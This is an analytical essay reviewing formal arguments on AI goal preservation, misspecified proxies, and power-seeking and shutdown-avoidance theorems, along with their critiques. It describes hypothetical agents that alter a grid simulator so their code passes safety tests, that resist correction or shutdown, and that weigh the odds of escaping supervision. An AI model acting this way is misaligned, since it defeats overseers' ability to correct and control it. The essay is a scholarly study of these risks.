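Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires goal preservation. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent which drops its goal doesn't fail to take the means to its ends. It can pursue the goal properly while it has it, and once it has dropped the goal, there is nothing left for it to neglect. One reply is that a realistic agent treats dropping the goal as an action like any other, and can see when it acts that this will lead to fewer paperclips. But that reply applies to only one kind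 of agent. Hedonistic and ignorant agents are maximisers too, so the practical question is which kind developers will build, and the concept of rationality can't settle that.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* defends a weaker claim, that instrumental rationality biases an agent's choices towards preserving its desires even if those desires are selected at random. This bias is compatible with the timing problem, because an agent that tends to keep its goals need not be irrational when it changes them.

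### Leaving something out

If an agent keeps its first goal, its designer needs to know how much harm a small mistake in that goal can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study mistakes of omission. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and the human wants more of each. All the attributes share one limit, so when the world is at the limit, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot maximizes a proxy that includes only $J$ of the $L$ attributes.

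In the paper's example, a company ranks posts for its users. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so their proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls.

A smaller example, which isn't from their paper, shows why. The human's true utility is $\ln a + \ln b$, and the proxy is $a$ alone. Each attribute must be at least 1, and $a + b$ can be at most 100.

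| Stage | $a$ (the proxy) | $b$ (left out) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| No spare resources left | 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| All gains lost | 95.8 | 4.2 | 5.99 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

The robot first uses up the spare resources, which harms nobody. After that, it can raise $a$ only by taking from $b$. At (80, 20), one more unit of $b$ would be worth about four times as much to the human as one more unit of $a$, but the proxy doesn't include $b$.

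Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a steady state under such a robot, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The proof uses a swap, much like the one for the Bit Universe. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a proxy attribute, and score higher.

Whether the human ends up worse off depends on how low $b$ can fall. If $b$ could never fall below 10, the robot would stop at (90, 10) with a true utility of 6.80, and the human would be better off than at the start. If $b$ could fall to 0.0001, true utility would end at −4.61. The paper's main theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited losses. It concerns the set of feasible states that give the human at least utility $u$. If this set is compact (closed, and bounded in every direction) for every $u$, then optimising any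 incomplete proxy eventually pushes her utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some $u$, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while repeatedly returning her to at least that utility.

The condition is easier to understand through a case that fails it. If the true utility is $a + b$ and the attributes can fall without limit, the robot can exchange $b$ for $a$ forever while the total stays at 100. The human loses nothing, because she doesn't mind which attribute she gets. The damage in the first version comes from diminishing returns, since each further unit of $a$ is worth less to her and each lost unit of $b$ hurts more. Diminishing returns are realistic for most things people value. The single shared limit is more questionable, because it means the robot always gains by sacrificing whatever the designer forgot,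 and some forgotten things may use nothing that the robot needs.

A proxy can also go wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is about proxies that give a small reward to something useful only as a means. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching the real goal but must then wait 1,000 steps, while the proxy mistakenly gives it 5 per step for staying at a useful halfway point. An agent that maximises its average reward will stay at the halfway point forever, because the goal gives only about 0.1 per step.

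### When the human keeps revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let the human check the world at regular intervals and choose whether to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. These checks alone don't guarantee her any gain, because a destructive robot could wipe out a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check, however soon that comes. She can only be sure of avoiding a loss by switching the robot off immediately, which gains her nothing.

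The human's prospects improve if the robot is *efficient*, meaning it takes from omitted attributes only to raise the ones in the proxy. At each check, the human chooses the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much she gains from an attribute per unit of the shared resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close to the current state, any increase in such a proxy also increases true utility. If the robot moves slowly enough to stay close until the next check, she gains in every round. The guarantee no longer holds when her $J + 1$ most sensitive attributes all have equal sensitivity.

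In the illustration, she would step in at (80, 20) and change the proxy from $a$ to $b$. If the robot shifts ten units between checks, the world passes through (70, 30) and (60, 40) to (50, 50), where true utility is 7.82, the highest possible. If the robot is instead fast enough to finish between checks, she first looks when the world is at (99, 1) and changes the proxy to $b$. By the next check the world is at (1, 99), so she changes it back to $a$. She corrects the robot at every check, but finds a true utility of 4.60 each time.

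Another remedy is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. If the human also updates the proxy, each time choosing the most and the least sensitive attributes, the world converges to the best feasible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this would be hard to implement, because nobody has a list of everything the robot must leave alone. The human also has to know at every update which attributes matter most to her, including any she has never managed to put into a proxy.

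As they point out, updating also has the more basic requirement that the robot not interfere with it. Their own robot never does, because it treats each new proxy as if it would last forever, like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent. A realistic agent would behave differently, because at (80, 20), with $a$ as its goal, it can foresee that the human's correction will reduce $a$ to 50 when it could otherwise reach 99. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, criticise naive thought experiments that place the utility function "somewhere outside of the universe". The updating model does the same with the proxy, since the human can always change it and the robot never can.

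### Specifying a safe objective in advance

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a designer must supply in advance to make an objective safe. The designer's true reward function gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything a coding agent observes while it maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent receives a proxy reward function, learns how its world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both reward functions are *consequentialist*, meaning they score the outcome, not the actions that led to it.

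Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is useless but harmless, like a humanoid robot with random settings that falls over and lies there. The *primordial value* is the true reward the designer can expect when an agent that knows the world well optimises a reward function unrelated to her wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world completely, so they expect this value to be near zero, well below the contemporary value.

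Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which lies between the two baselines and is at least the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. This definition is so broad that, with the threshold at the top of its range, any expected loss compared with an idle agent counts as a catastrophe. In the paper's own, more serious example, an agent that has to reduce power cuts notices that most of them are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit. It loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests, leaving the whole grid at risk.

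The main theorem puts a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, $\bar V$ is the primordial value and $\bar\sigma$ is its standard deviation. $d(x\|y)$ is roughly the number of bits it takes to raise a success rate from $y$ to $x$, and $p$ measures *attainability*. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in, and $p$ is the highest of these probabilities.

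A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose the agent could be in any of 1,000 equally likely worlds, each with a different set of attainable outcomes, and one outcome in a hundred is safe. The designer doesn't know which world it will be, and she wants a safe result at least half the time. Raising the chance from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits per world. Information about the outcomes in one world doesn't help in another, so she needs at least 2,330 bits in total.

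With a billion worlds, the minimum is about 290 megabytes, which is a lot but achievable. Marklund and colleagues get far larger figures by suggesting that it may take terabytes to specify a single outcome, and that the designer may need millions or billions of them. But if safe outcomes are common, it can take only a few bits to pick one out, even if describing it in full takes terabytes. The formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

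The theorem also has demanding conditions. The agent must know its world and maximise the proxy exactly. The designer's wishes must be independent of what is attainable, although what people want often depends on what they think they can get. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent of each other, so knowing that one blackout is bad does not help predict whether a nearly identical one is.

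Marklund and colleagues relax this last condition in a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into independent groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward. They argue that the bound stays large, because similar outcomes will usually be attainable in the same worlds. That may be true of narrow groups, but a broad group such as "the grid runs much as it did last year" might be attainable in almost every world. Then $p$ is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The objective could still be hard to specify, but the theorem would no longer prove it.

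They also show that limited capability can turn a poor proxy into a useful one, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from them. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy that needs no more than that many, and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. Optimising this proxy slightly favours better policies on average, as long as the uninformed policies sometimes differ in quality. In the illustration with $a$ and $b$, the corresponding policy would stop at (80, 20). However, the theorem doesn't show how to find the right level, or that one exists for a proxy the designer already has, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny.

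### The claim about current systems

According to the abstract of their paper, the results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". This is right in one respect. The bound measures information, so it applies equally whether a designer writes the reward in code, learns it from people's choices or derives it from a written constitution.

In other respects the claim is too broad. Developers who train a language model to imitate human text reward its actions directly, but the theorems cover only rewards for outcomes. Developers also revise a reward when they see what a system does with it. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they find it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to a designer who must finish the list before the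 agent starts.

An objective also differs from the system that developers train on it. Developers often stop training early and release the system with frozen parameters, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, but only measurements of deployed systems can establish that. Their claim is easier to defend as a conditional: if an agent with excellent knowledge of its world exactly maximised one of today's reward functions, and nobody corrected it, the expected result would be catastrophic unless the designer had supplied enough information.

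### Which results need a fixed objective

The goal-preservation argument assumes that an agent scores its future by the goal it has when it chooses. The argument then predicts that the goal will last, but doesn't assume it. If training changes the goal before the agent can prevent it, the agent will protect the new goal instead.

The losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model require only a proxy that changes too slowly. In the illustration, true utility starts to fall when $a$ passes 80, and the human has lost all her gains by 95.8. A weekly check is enough if the robot takes a year to get from 80 to 95.8, but not if it takes an hour. With a destructive robot, no interval between checks is short enough. The agent stuck at its halfway point also does harm only until somebody corrects its reward, which somebody probably will because the agent visibly never finishes anything.

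Marklund and colleagues' bound applies only if the designer completes the objective in advance. In the example with 1,000 worlds, if she can wait until the agent has found out which world it is in, she needs to identify a safe outcome only for that world, and the minimum drops from 2,330 bits to 2.33. For this to work, the agent has to tell her what is attainable and do nothing irreversible until she answers. An agent that already scores the future by its first proxy has no reason to wait, but an agent that treats her answer as evidence about its goal, like the robot in the off-switch game, may have good reason to.

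## Optimal and near-optimal policies

In nearly every result so far, the agent finds the best possible plan for its objective. No trained system does this in a complicated environment, so a theorem about optimal agents may not apply to the systems people build. The best-known theorems of this kind are Turner and colleagues' theorems about power. Two later papers try to reach similar conclusions from weaker assumptions.

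### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from the distribution $\mathcal D$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The factor at the front turns the total, which would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, into a kind of average reward per step.

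In the lobby example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. An agent that has shut down gets the reward for shutdown, which is 1/2 on average, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. An agent in the room can pick the best of three endings, and the highest of three draws is 3/4 on average, so the room has a power of 3/4. A very patient agent in the lobby can still choose among all four endings, so the lobby has a power of 4/5. Going through the door lowers the agent's power slightly, but it still counts as power-seeking relative to accepting shutdown, because the definition only compares actions with each other and shutdown lowers the agent's power more.

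The formula assumes that the agent acts optimally, because it uses $V^*$. If the agent picked exits at random, it would get 1/2 on average in the room, the same as after shutdown, so the door would give it no power.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace $V^*$ with the value of the best policy the agent knows about. Their example has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. On the right, one action leads to the first ending, one to the second, and all the others to a third. With the same random rewards as before, a perfect agent's power is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, where it can pick the best of three endings. An agent that learns by trial and error will practically never find the two rare actions, so its power is 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right.

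Even a perfect agent doesn't always do best by seeking power. The same paper gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. This can happen because power is an average of how much the agent could get, while how often an action is optimal doesn't depend on how much better it is than the alternatives.

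### What "most reward functions" means

Power depends on the distribution of rewards. If the distribution always gave shutdown the highest reward, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid picking one distribution by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements.

The four endings in the lobby example had rewards of 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the endings. A very patient agent goes to whichever ending has the 0.9, and shutdown has it in 6 of the 24 arrangements. Shutdown is therefore best in 1 case in 4, as it was with random draws. (Turner and colleagues also rearrange the rewards of passing states such as the lobby and the room, but these don't affect where a very patient agent ends up, so the proportion is the same.)

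Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an *orbit*. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as disagree. This is a weak majority, since a tie is enough, and their theorems have further conditions for ruling out a tie in every orbit. The theorems don't give the figure of 3/4, which comes from counting the rearrangements directly.

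The definition applies to any reward function, including one that a designer chose with care, but this generality also limits what she can learn from it. If she reliably gives shutdown the highest reward, 18 of the 24 arrangements of rewards still favour the door, but her agent has one of the other six. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. The count could be correct and still not predict anything about real agents.

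### The two main theorems

One theorem shows when keeping more options open is optimal. If everything an agent could do after action A has a counterpart among the things it could do after action B, and B leaves it more options, then B is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. The counterparts must be exact, meaning that pairs of states can be swapped so that each possible future after A becomes a possible future after B, with the same timing. The agent must also have no other way of reaching the states that A and B lead to.

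The lobby fails this test. Shutdown is one step away and the endings behind the door are two steps away, so no swap of states turns one future into the other. The delay can reverse the result. Suppose the lobby and the room are worth 0 and the agent discounts heavily, with $\gamma = 0.4$. If shutdown is counted at its full reward, the best ending behind the door is worth at most $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. Shutdown is therefore best whenever its reward is 0.4 or more, which is true in 18 of the 24 arrangements.

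Adding a short corridor before shutdown would restore the symmetry. Swapping the corridor with the room, and shutdown with A, would turn the path to shutdown into the path to A. Going through the door would then be optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor.

The other theorem removes the problem of timing by considering only the agent's average reward over an unlimited future. All that matters then is where the agent settles, which may be a single state or a loop of states. If one group of these resting places contains a copy of another group, and neither shares any states with the remaining resting places, then for most reward functions the larger group is at least as likely to contain the best one. So if an agent can choose among three or more states where it could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions lead the agent to settle somewhere else. Modellers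 often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that settles elsewhere must avoid shutdown completely. The lobby satisfies these conditions without a corridor.

In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost stays on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still end up in thousands of other states. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, though few of them resemble the game's usual score. The theorem concerns only where an agent ends up, so it allows for a robot that idles in the middle of a room for an hour, as long as the robot doesn't stay there forever.

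Keeping options open can also be harmless. By the same reasoning, Turner and colleagues expect an optimal robot in a room with a vase to avoid breaking it immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer possible futures.

Both theorems require a finite MDP in which the agent always knows what state it is in. Exact copies are also hard to find when chance affects different parts of the world differently. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in messier settings, but they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they have not proved superintelligent systems will seek power.

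### Decision rules that can be redirected

A nearly optimal agent's behaviour in the lobby depends on how it chooses among the endings that are good enough. Suppose it always ends up with a reward of at least 0.3. Shutdown meets this standard in 18 of the 24 arrangements, and in those the agent might accept shutdown every time or never.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a condition called *retargetability*. The paper considers any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives each outcome a probability. The rule is retargetable from shutdown to the door if, whenever it favours shutdown, rearranging the parameter can make it favour the door.

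Their main theorem applies to rules that can be redirected from shutdown to the door by $n$ different rearrangements of the parameters. Each rearrangement must produce a setting that the model allows, and two different rearrangements must never produce the same setting. At least $n$ times as many settings then favour the door as favour shutdown, because each setting that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that favour the door, and no two settings share a partner. For the optimal agent in the lobby, $n$ is 3, because swapping the reward of shutdown with that of A, B or C always sends the agent through the door. The 6 arrangements that favour shutdown therefore have 18 partners.

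The table applies several rules to the 24 arrangements of the lobby's rewards, for a very patient agent.

| How the agent decides | Average chance of shutdown | Arrangements in which shutdown is likelier than the door |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best ending | 1/4 | 6 |
| Picks the worst ending | 1/4 | 6 |
| Picks each ending with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}/0.2}$ | 1/4 | 6 |
| Picks at random among endings worth at least 0.3 | 1/4 | 0 |
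| Picks any ending at random | 1/4 | 0 |
| Picks an action at random in every state | 1/2 | 0 (always a tie) |
| Accepts shutdown if it is worth at least 0.3, otherwise goes through the door | 3/4 | 18 |
| Always accepts shutdown | 1 | 24 |

Under the third rule, which is noisy, the agent accepts shutdown about 75% of the time when shutdown has the highest reward and about 17% of the time when it has the second-highest. The fourth is a *satisficer*, which looks for an ending that is good enough instead of the best one. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule is retargetable if it depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, as the first four rules do.

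An agent that looks for the worst ending avoids shutdown exactly as often as one that looks for the best. The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore comes from treating the endings alike apart from their rewards, when three of the four are behind the door, and not from being good at getting reward. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include a rule with no utility function. It takes a number from 1 to 6 and leads Pac-Man to his death only if the number is 1.

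The two satisficers in the table accept the same minimum reward, but one has no preference among the acceptable endings, while the other checks shutdown first and stops there if it meets the minimum. No rearrangement of rewards removes that habit, so the theorem doesn't apply to the second agent. The extreme case is an agent that always accepts shutdown, and Turner and Tadepalli use such a "stubborn" rule to illustrate what their theorem leaves out. Agents that aren't optimal can therefore be safe or dangerous. To get a safe one, a designer would have to make the agent treat shutdown differently from other outcomes.

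### Redirecting actions and redirecting outcomes

The conclusion also depends on whether the parameter determines the agent's actions or the ending it aims for. An agent that picks a random action in the lobby accepts shutdown half the time, but one that picks a random ending and then heads for it accepts shutdown only a quarter of the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

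Turner and Tadepalli develop the point with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts with five actions, including climbing down a ladder. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the best one, four fifths of the arrangements of rewards favour something other than the ladder. But if rewards depend on where the player ends up, and every other action would kill the player, most arrangements favour the ladder because it is the only way to the rest of the game. The same theorem gives opposite predictions for the two agents. Turner and Tadepalli think that agents that respond only to rewards for actions are less worrying but also less useful.

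Leaving the temple's first room is a better test of long-term behaviour. Many more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so an agent that optimises the screen it will see after 1,000 steps usually leaves. Real learning algorithms may fail to leave. DQN, an early method for training game-playing networks, explores so poorly that no reward for collecting items gets it out of the room. Because these rewards can't redirect DQN outside, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

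The first room has only a key, but a better algorithm might explore three more rooms, where it can find a sword. If the key is worth more than the sword, the trained agent may stay in the first room. Swapping the two rewards sends it out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that Go-Explore, a later algorithm that finished the game, is probably even easier to redirect because it finds far more of what the game contains.

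From this they cautiously conclude that better training methods will make systems more likely to seek power. Developers want methods that can teach a system many different tasks, and such a method is easy to redirect. On this view, systems that couldn't stay switched on against their designers' wishes were safe because they were incapable, not because their goals were good. Marklund and colleagues' result about limited capability is consistent with this. The argument is plausible for agents that learn from rewards for outcomes, but the theorem doesn't cover Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that a highly trained agent will have goals of its own and that different rewards will produce different goals. If many different rewards produced much the same goal, changing the reward wouldn't redirect the agent, however capable the training method was.

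### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take up this missing step in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They start from the worry that training shapes an agent's goal, so the goal is not a random choice from all possible goals. They answer that training may leave the goal undetermined in just the situations that matter.

They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent pursuing the coin and an agent pursuing the end of the level behave identically. When researchers moved the coin, a trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

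Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or continue. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so training doesn't constrain their rewards, and rearranging those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. The proof swaps the reward of shutdown with that of a *recurrent* state, one that the agent can visit again and again. If shutdown was the best choice before the swap, it isn't afterwards. With $n$ recurrent states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

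Their scoring favours shutdown less than the lobby example does, because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once instead of at every step. Suppose the agent has never seen the lobby or anything beyond it, and the rewards for shutdown, A, B and C are again 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in some order. The discounted number of visits to an ending behind the door is $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This is above 1 if $\gamma$ is above 1/2, and the theorem then guarantees that at least 3/4 of the arrangements favour the door. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the visits add up to 9, so the agent would choose shutdown only if its reward were more than nine times that of every other ending. This is not true in any of the 24 arrangements, so the agent always goes through the door.

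Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random choice from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is patient enough.
- No state from training is reachable from the new one.

Each assumption excludes some cases. If rewards could be negative, an agent facing only states with negative rewards would have a reason to shut down. If the agent could return to familiar states, their rewards would have to stay consistent with its training, so the proof couldn't rearrange them freely. The shutdown state must also be new to the agent, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that rehearsed shutdown during training and was rewarded for accepting it, unless the agent treats the real shutdown as different from the rehearsals. It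 might well notice a difference that the developer overlooked.

Krakovna and Kramar's model also assumes that the agent behaves optimally for its learned goal, both in training and in the new state. A real system makes mistakes in training, and the definition of the compatible set would treat each mistake as optimal for the agent's goal. An agent that once took a wrong turn would need a goal that rewards the wrong turn. Turner and Tadepalli weaken the optimality assumption, but they average over every arrangement of the parameter instead of using only the goals that fit the training, as Krakovna and Kramar do. Neither paper proves a result for an imperfect agent whose goal came from training.

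### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Thorstad argues that even if the theorems apply to future systems, they support the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity, but Turner and colleagues' theorems support a claim about shutdown, most naturally that an agent that already has such a dangerous goal will resist being switched off. That claim is a reply to people who think a dangerous system would be easy to stop, but it doesn't show that the system would be dangerous in the first place. Thorstad calls this *premise shifting*.

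Turner and colleagues also conjecture, more broadly, that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. They admit that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents, and their MDPs contain no other agents.

Thorstad considers two ways to bridge the gap. An agent that wants to keep its options open might need as many resources as it could get. He replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people could also close off options, for instance by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. Valuing options also doesn't mean valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Alternatively, someone could appeal to the word "power" in the theorems. But power there means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent can seek that in order to save the whales. (Thorstad has a further objection,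 that replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states would reverse the count, but it concerns the MDP more than the missing premise.)

A better reply is to apply the theorems to a different choice, since their mathematics isn't specific to shutdown. Suppose an agent's human supervisors allow it to reach 3 endings, and it could reach 30 others if it escaped their control. If we treat all the rewards symmetrically, the best ending is one of the permitted three in only 1 case in 11. Most arrangements of the rewards therefore make it optimal for the agent to escape supervision, which is much closer to disempowering people than avoiding shutdown is. Turner and Tadepalli have something like this in mind when they predict that capable agents will seek outcomes that require power.

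Tarsney gives a reason to take this reply more seriously as the possible gains grow. He argues that results about instrumental convergence are more likely to predict behaviour if agents can acquire absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power could still do almost anything it could have done before, including leaving people alone, which weakens the objection that taking over would close off options. But he also proves that any notion of power that many different goals would recommend must leave some pairs of options unranked, so in many situations the usefulness of power doesn't help to predict what an agent will do.

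The reply also has to account for the chance that an escape fails. If the rewards are random draws between 0 and 1, the best of the 3 permitted endings is worth 0.75 on average and the best of the 30 others is worth 0.97. If a failed escape ends in shutdown, worth 0.5 on average, an agent with these average values would gain 0.22 by escaping and lose 0.25 by failing. It should therefore try only if its chance of success is above about 53%, and it would stay where it is if supervision kept the chance below that. The chance of success depends on the agent's abilities and on how people guard against escape, and the theorems address neither.

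*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues separately that many goals give an agent a reason to seek power, that training would reinforce such goals, and that misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power. The theorems mainly support the first claim, about incentives. Thorstad is therefore right that they don't establish the catastrophic premise by themselves, although the supervision example shows that they can support one part of a longer argument for it.

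### Turner's later assessment

Turner once drew strong conclusions from this work. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system a reason to take over the world. He estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. He didn't derive this figure from the theorems, but he thought they showed how much was at stake.

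Two years later he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He didn't withdraw the proofs. He blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward, which had led him to study optimal policies for reward functions as if they described trained systems.

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network. These adjustments make behaviour that led to high reward more likely, but the resulting system may not pursue reward at all. Turner and Tadepalli made this point in a footnote to their 2022 paper, explaining that a system trained with a reward function need not keep optimising that function in new situations.

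Turner at first defended the study of optimal policies in an online discussion. He pointed out that developers often use algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy if they run for long enough, and argued that anyone who expects a system to be safe before it reaches that policy, but not once it does, should be able to explain why. His critic compared this to predicting human behaviour from the arrangement of neurons that would be best for reproduction. People with such brains would probably know an enormous amount at birth, so studying them would not help predict what real people do. Turner later wrote that the critic had been right.

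The comparison is persuasive for systems far from the optimum. It is weaker for narrow tasks such as simple board games, where training can come close to perfect play. Turner's earlier challenge also remains a reasonable safety test, because a developer who relies on a system never getting good enough at its task should have evidence that it won't.

Turner still thinks that the theorems are informative about agents that plan with their own utility function, expressed in the concepts they use for planning. Whether a trained system is such an agent depends on its internals, and its designer can't tell from the reward function she wrote. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about learned goals of roughly this kind, but it assumes that the agent has such a goal.

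## The Markov decision process as a picture of the world

The theorems about power assume a particular kind of world, the Markov decision process (MDP), as well as a particular kind of agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains why researchers like MDPs. Every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so a theorem about optimal policies always has a policy to apply to. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists the MDP as the first of the field's three core tenets. The other two, learning as a search for the best policy and the agent as a maximiser of reward, build on it.

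Four features of this picture matter for the results about AI risk.

| What the picture builds in | What it leaves out | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of states | Other ways of dividing up the same world | Turner and colleagues' and Krakovna and Kramar's claims about "most" goals |
| Shutdown as one state with no exit | Everything that happens after the agent shuts down | The same papers' conclusions about avoiding shutdown |
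| Reward added up over time | Goals that depend on how events combine | Turner and colleagues' definition of power, and any result that changes with $\gamma$ |
| An agent outside the world | Damage to the agent, or interference with its goal or reward | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for a human who keeps updating the proxy |

The last feature isn't peculiar to MDPs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't use one, but their robot is just as separate from its world.

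### Dreamland

The modeller decides how many states an MDP has, and Thorstad uses this freedom to challenge the theorems. He replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave the network. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

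Thorstad doesn't say how many states are needed, but ten are enough in the lobby example. Suppose the agent can also stay in any Dreamland state indefinitely. A very patient agent will settle in whichever state has the highest reward among the ten in Dreamland and A, B and C behind the door. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the best state is in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13, or 77% of the time. The door is now optimal 23% of the time, down from 75%, although neither the agent nor the places behind the door have changed.

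Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the threat by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the ten states are and value them similarly. Thorstad is very sympathetic to the second answer, but he points out that it gives up the counting argument. If ten connected states make no more difference to the agent than one, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that modellers draw it as a single state.

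A defender could keep the second answer but change how outcomes are counted. If all ten Dreamland states have the same reward, there are only four independent draws, and Dreamland is best in 1 case in 4, just as shutdown was. Small differences between the ten states barely change this. Suppose they share a random base value between 0 and 1, and each adds its own random variation of at most 0.05 up or down. Dreamland is then best about 29% of the time. On this view, we should count outcomes that the agent values differently, and most goals probably depend more on differences in the outside world than on differences between Dreamland states.

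I find no way to get that last claim out of an MDP, however.

It is plausible, but it is a claim about goals that the structure of the world can't establish. It also applies to the places behind the door. If the agent valued A, B and C equally, a single draw would set the value of all three, and the door would be optimal only half the time.

Another reply is to count in finer detail. A computer with 100 bits of memory has about $10^{30}$ internal states, so Dreamland's states can easily outnumber any short list of places. But the computer is part of the world, so the world has at least as many states as the computer. A count of physical states would therefore favour the agent that keeps its access to the world. However, a random reward function at this level of detail would give unrelated values to two worlds that differ by one atom. Training is unlikely to produce such a goal, so the count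 would no longer describe systems anyone might build.

The single shutdown state also leaves out what happens in the world after the agent stops. A paperclip machine's goal includes the paperclips the factory makes after the machine stops, so it might accept shutdown if a better machine were about to replace it. To represent this, an MDP needs many states after shutdown, even though the agent has no choice among them.

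### Tasks that no reward function captures

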